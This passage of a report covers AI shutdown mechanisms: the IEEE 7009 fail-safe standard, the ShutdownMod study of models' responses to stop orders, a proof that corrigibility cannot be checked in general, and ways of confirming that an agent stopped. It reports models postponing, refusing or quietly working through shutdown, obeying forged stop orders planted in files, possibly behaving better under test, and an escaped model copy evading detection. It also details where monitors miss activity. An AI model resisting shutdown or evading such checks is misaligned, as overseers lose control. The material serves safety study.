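Under the rule, a clean record bounds the rate of random faults but not of sabotage, because an adversary could leave the stop working in every drill and disable it in the emergency. The statistics are therefore most useful for mechanisms the agent can't reach, such as the provider's power to revoke a credential.

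### A standard for failing safely

In July 2024, IEEE, an association of engineers that also writes technical standards, published IEEE 7009-2024, a standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. IEEE (2024) describes it as a baseline of specific methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms. Under the standard, these mechanisms should be robust, transparent and accountable. It is intended for users and regulators as well as developers. Wallace, who chairs the group that wrote the standard, calls it a "requirement-based framework" in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, an introduction to the literature behind it.

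An earlier description of the standard's scope, listed on StandICT.eu, a European website that tracks standards, included procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely, "on a scale from weak to strong". Such a scale would have let a hospital compare the stops of two competing AI services. The published scope mentions neither the procedures nor the scale, so a buyer shouldn't treat conformity with the standard as a measured failure rate.

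The standard also predates most of the systems this report covers, as IEEE approved the project in 2017. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022) illustrated the draft with two use cases, one from a highly regulated sector and one from a lightly regulated one. The working group is now writing an extension, IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, on how to intervene when a system in operation behaves abnormally.

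### Asking models to stop

Whether a model will accept an order is a separate matter from whether the machinery works, and the obvious way to find out is to give the order and watch. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, do this with recordings of agents at work:

1. They record an agent's run on a task, or take an existing recording.
2. They cut the recording at some point and keep everything before the cut.
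3. They insert a shutdown request and ask the model under test for its next response.

Since any recording will do, testers can keep making new tests from fresh material, which models are less likely to have seen in training.

The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask a controller to check the request's digital signature. Its instructions identify the trusted operator's key beforehand, so it can tell a genuine order from a forgery. If the signature is valid, the model must still choose whether to stop. The controller counts a response as non-compliant if the model postpones, refuses or proposes more work on the task, and blocks any proposed commands so that no work continues during the test.

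The requests came in six versions. One was a plain order to stop, and another invoked a human overseer. The others cited a production incident, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a nearly exhausted budget. Biyani and colleagues inserted each at ten points in 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified, which consists of bugs in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, where agents work by typing commands; and SWE-chat, which contains real developers' sessions with coding agents. With seven models, this made 63,000 planned trials. They also ran a smaller test on the first two collections with no signature and no way to check who had sent the request. The table gives the percentage of non-compliant responses:

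| Model | SWE-bench, signed | Terminal-Bench, signed | SWE-chat, signed | SWE-bench, unsigned | Terminal-Bench, unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 11.0 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
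| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 23.0 |

Across all models, the non-compliance rates for signed requests were 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent without signatures. The signature may not account for all of the difference, because the accompanying instructions also told the model that a shutdown request might arrive and how to answer it.

The non-compliance rate doesn't include every failure to stop. Some responses were empty or malformed, with neither a stop nor further work, and the controller counted these separately. An operator in an emergency can't treat such a response as a stop. On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek's non-compliance rate was 8.5 per cent, but it stopped in only 71.5 per cent of trials. Fable 5 had no non-compliant responses there but gave no usable answer in 6 per cent of trials.

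When models didn't comply, they often carried on working. Only 17 per cent of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench, and 29 per cent on Terminal-Bench, openly postponed or refused the shutdown. A monitor that looks for refusals would miss most of the rest, so it has to watch for new tool calls. Models also sometimes failed to comply with orders that had a valid signature. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of non-compliant responses came after the controller had confirmed that the order was genuine.

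A separate AI system sorted the reasons that models gave for not complying. On Terminal-Bench, the most common was that the request looked suspicious (39 per cent), though few of these responses had used the signature check. Other reasons were that the task took priority or that the work was nearly done. Some responses treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry, as when Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-bench, half the non-compliant responses gave no reason. Some on SWE-chat probably used the wrong command by mistake, since 18.5 per cent accepted the order in words but then chose the command for postponing it. The stated reasons may not be what caused the behaviour.

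The results also depend on wording and timing. Among the unsigned requests, the budget warning failed in 21 per cent of SWE-bench trials and 31 per cent of Terminal-Bench trials, compared with 1 and 3 per cent for the order from a human overseer. No wording worked best in every setting. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's non-compliance with signed requests fell from 22 per cent near the start of a task to 3 per cent near the end, while DeepSeek's on SWE-bench rose from 2 to 6 per cent. A test that used only one wording at one point in the task could have made either model look much better or worse than it was.

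### Stopping for the wrong person

A model that obeys every order to stop will also obey a forged one. Biyani and colleagues hid the human-overseer request in files and query results that the models read during their work, 32 times for each model. The models should have kept working, but Gemini stopped 26 times, Grok 15, GPT-5.6-Sol 12 and Fable 5 once. Qwen never stopped. Gemini and Grok, which stopped most often, were also among the most obedient models when the unsigned request was genuine.

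Signatures can resolve this trade-off, but only if models check them. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped in 99.7 per cent of its signed Terminal-Bench trials but obtained a confirmed signature in only 7 per cent, so its high stopping rate may partly reflect a readiness to accept any order. Because all the requests in those trials were genuine, the study doesn't show how well the models would have rejected a forgery when they could check signatures.

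### What the rates can't show

Other tests have produced higher figures. Schlatter and colleagues designed tests in which a shutdown would leave a task unfinished, and some models interfered with the shutdown in most runs.

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. Fable 5 had no non-compliant responses in 3,000 signed Terminal-Bench trials. If those trials were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its non-compliance rate at 0.1 per cent. But they came from only 50 tasks, each used 60 times. If the result depended entirely on the task, there would in effect be 50 trials, and the bound would be about 6 per cent. The right bound is probably somewhere in between, and it applies only to tasks like these. Even at a rate of 0.1 per cent, a developer that orders 100,000 agents to stop can expect 100 to carry on.

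Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. To see how recognisable their tests were, Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation. The average was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. For SWE-chat it rose from 0.43 before the shutdown request to 0.79 after it, so the request made the conversation look more like a test. However, transcripts from real use averaged 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests looked about as much like evaluations as real conversations did.

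The results don't show that the tested models recognised the tests, or that recognition changed their behaviour. Terminal-Bench was the most recognisable of the three collections and had the most non-compliance, but the collections differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of recognisability. A better experiment would use the same tasks and requests throughout and vary only the signs that reveal that it is a test.

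ShutdownMod measures only what a model does after it receives an order, so an agent that misled its supervisor into never giving the order would score as fully compliant. The tests also cover only goals given in the model's instructions. A model that acquired its own goal in training might resist more strongly and have more reason to behave well in a test. All the tasks were in software engineering, so the results may not carry over to agents that do other work, such as paying refunds.

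Real incidents add little evidence. Besides the Cruise robotaxi, Perez found only one case of resistance. In 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting a political topic into unrelated answers and continued despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

### What a proof can cover

Testing samples what a system does, whereas a formal proof covers every case that its assumptions allow. Engineers can write such a proof for a stop controller if it is small enough. Suppose the company's permission service renews the refund agent's permission only if no stop is on record. Three yes-or-no facts describe the service's state: whether a stop is on record, whether someone has reset it, and whether a permission is in force. A program can check all eight combinations and every step between them, and confirm that the service never renews a permission after a stop unless someone has reset the stop first.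 If each permission lasts 300 seconds and the clocks differ by at most 10 seconds, the provider will therefore accept no new refund more than 310 seconds after the stop goes on record.

This result holds even for sequences of events that no tester would think of, but only if the provider enforces the expiry, the clocks stay within the limit, and nobody else issues permissions. Engineers still have to test these conditions. Larger programs can be verified too. In 2009, researchers completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The proof assumes that the hardware and the compiler, which translates the code for the machine, work correctly.

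A language model is a much harder subject. It has billions of weights, and nobody has a precise specification of what counts as accepting a stop in every conversation. Nayebi shows that there is also a limit in principle. He asks whether a checker could take any agent and any environment and always determine correctly whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, for instance by disabling its off switch. He proves that no such checker exists:

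1. Take any computer program *P*.
2. Build an agent that does nothing unless *P* finishes running, and then commits one violation.
3. A checker that could tell whether this agent will ever commit a violation could also tell whether *P* will ever finish.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

The theorem assumes that the agent may be any program, which is reasonable if an attacker has rewritten it. It also sets no time limit and requires the checker to always answer and never be wrong. It does not rule out proving that a particular agent is safe, just as people can prove that many particular programs finish. Nayebi extends the result to current proposals for having AI systems help people oversee other AI systems, for example by debating each other, and shows that none of these proposals can certify every agent for all time.

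The problem becomes decidable if the checker examines only the first *H* steps. In principle, it can then simulate every possible run of that length. This is seldom practical, because an agent with two possible outcomes at each of 100 steps has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible runs. Nayebi therefore proposes a checker that samples runs. It simulates the agent in its environment many times, adds random noise to each result to protect private data, and classifies the agent as safe if the estimated share of runs with a violation is below a quarter. He assumes that *H* grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the agent's and environment's description and in the privacy settings, which keeps the running time manageable.

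The sampling method is weaker than the theorem suggests. Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with exactly zero probability of a violation within *H* steps. But an agent that committed a violation in one run out of ten would usually pass, because its estimated violation rate would be well below a quarter. The method can catch agents that misbehave in most runs, and it can't distinguish an agent that never misbehaves from one that rarely does. An auditor who wants to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 by sampling still needs about 3,000 clean runs. The simulation must also match the world the agent will work in, including the people who write to it.

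Nayebi says one way around his theorem is to restrict agents to a class that people can verify, but he thinks people are unlikely to accept this in practice. The company can, however, restrict the controller without restricting the agent. It can prove that the permission service never renews permission after a stop, whatever the agent does, provided the agent can't alter the service.

### Confirming that a stop took effect

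After the supervisor stops the refund agent, the agent's own report is the quickest evidence that it has stopped, but also the weakest. Biyani and colleagues count a reply as a stop if it accepts termination, but they note that such a reply doesn't establish that a process has shut down for good. The report may be false, or it may be accurate about the agent itself but omit a background job. It is still useful because the supervisor can use a list of scheduled jobs and open requests to decide where to look.

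Other signs don't depend on the agent's word, and each has its own blind spots:

| Sign | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw | The chips that run the model have gone idle | The agent program, which uses very little power, and anything on other machines |
| Network traffic | The server no longer sends requests | Jobs waiting to start, other routes out, and work left with outside services |
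| Revoked credential | The provider rejects a request made with it | Other credentials, and refunds that the provider has already accepted |
| Hardware attestation | A known machine has started up with approved software | What that software has done since, and machines that aren't on the list |
| Provider's records | No new refunds appear | Records that arrive late, and harm outside the payment system |

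Power readings work best when one model runs alone on a server. If that server draws 10 kilowatts when busy and 2 when idle, the drop is easy to see on its own meter. The same drop is only 0.08 per cent of the reading on a 10-megawatt data centre's meter. When several customers share the server, its power draw may hardly fall.

Traffic readings also need interpretation. Encryption hides what a message contains, so a request for another refund may look like a routine software update. A quiet connection doesn't prove that a model has stopped. The last version of the model that OpenAI found and shut down in July had little traffic and had escaped notice for days.

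The supervisor shouldn't rely on a message that the provider has revoked the credential. She can have a test program use it for a harmless request, such as reading an account balance, and check that the provider refuses. Some services exchange a credential for a temporary pass that stays valid until it expires, even if they revoke the credential first, so she should also test any pass the agent obtained before the stop.

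In hardware attestation, a security chip inside the server records which software the machine loaded at startup and signs the record with a secret key designed never to leave the chip. The supervisor's program sends a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can present an old record as a new one. If the supervisor has restarted the server with a clean system, attestation can confirm this remotely. It can't rule out that someone has since taken control of an approved program, and it fails if an attacker has extracted the key.

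Combining signs helps when they miss different cases. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that something is still running, and that a given sign would miss it one time in five but never raises a false alarm. If that sign shows nothing, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. A second, equally good sign that fails for unrelated reasons lowers it to about 0.2 per cent if it also shows nothing. If the second sign misses the same cases as the first, the chance stays at about 1 per cent. Power and traffic readings from the same server both miss a copy on another server, so it is better to combine either one with the provider's record of refunds, which covers every machine that uses the company's account.

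The supervisor also has to decide how long to keep watching. An agent that scheduled a job for nine the next morning produces no power draw, traffic or refunds at midnight. She can look for scheduled jobs in the agent's own list and in the records of the services it used, then watch until the last job would have run. Finding a job that was missing from the agent's list is a reason to search for others before she declares the stop complete.
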